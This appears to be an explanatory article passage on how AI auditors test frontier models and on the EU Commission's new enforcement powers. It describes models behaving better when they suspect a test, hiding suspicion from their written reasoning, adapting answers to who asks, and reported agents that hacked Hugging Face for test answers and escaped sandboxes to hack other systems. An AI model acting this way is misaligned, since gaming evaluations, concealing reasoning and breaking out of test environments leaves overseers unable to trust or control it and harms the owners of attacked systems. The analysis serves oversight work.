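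A hypothetical example shows how a test could greatly understate how often a model breaks the rules in real work. Suppose a model breaks the rules 3% of the time when it classifies a task as a possible test and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If it classifies 96% of evaluation scenarios as possible tests, the auditor will record a failure rate of about 4.5%. If it classifies only 10% of its real work that way, its failure rate there will be about 36%.

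Nobody knows whether Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or changing what it does. Knowing about a test doesn't guarantee good behavior either, since the agents that hacked Hugging Face were trying to obtain the answers to one. But some direct evidence suggests that models adapt to whoever is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, that kept the tasks the same and changed the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies.

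Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognized the user, but newer ones no longer do. The UK institute similarly reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An auditor who relies on written reasoning to detect suspicion could wrongly conclude that a model has none because it no longer writes it down.

One remedy for models recognizing tests is to change their internal state. Anthropic reported in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model misbehaved somewhat more often when the company suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. Outsiders would need white-box access to do the same. Auditors can also study records of real work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it doesn't detect that they are watching.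 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both methods, since several of the 2026 incidents came to light only when companies searched old logs.

Frequent model releases can also make parts of an assessment out of date. METR's four-company assessment covered the models in use up to mid-March. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Findings about a company's monitoring or management might still have applied after these releases, but the newer models would have needed their own tests.

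### Europe's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first half of 2026, its maximum fine would be nearly $1 billion, about a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

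By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month because their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission is therefore using what the companies disclosed, mostly by choice, as grounds for investigating them. That may be the right response to a serious failure, but it gives other developers a reason to disclose less when the law doesn't require it.

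The companies may have a defense, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test stopped being exempt once the agents reached other people's computers. OpenAI could reply that it never meant to test anything outside its sandbox. The defense is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Freedman and Hadfield say was already public, than for the unreleased model that worked alongside it.
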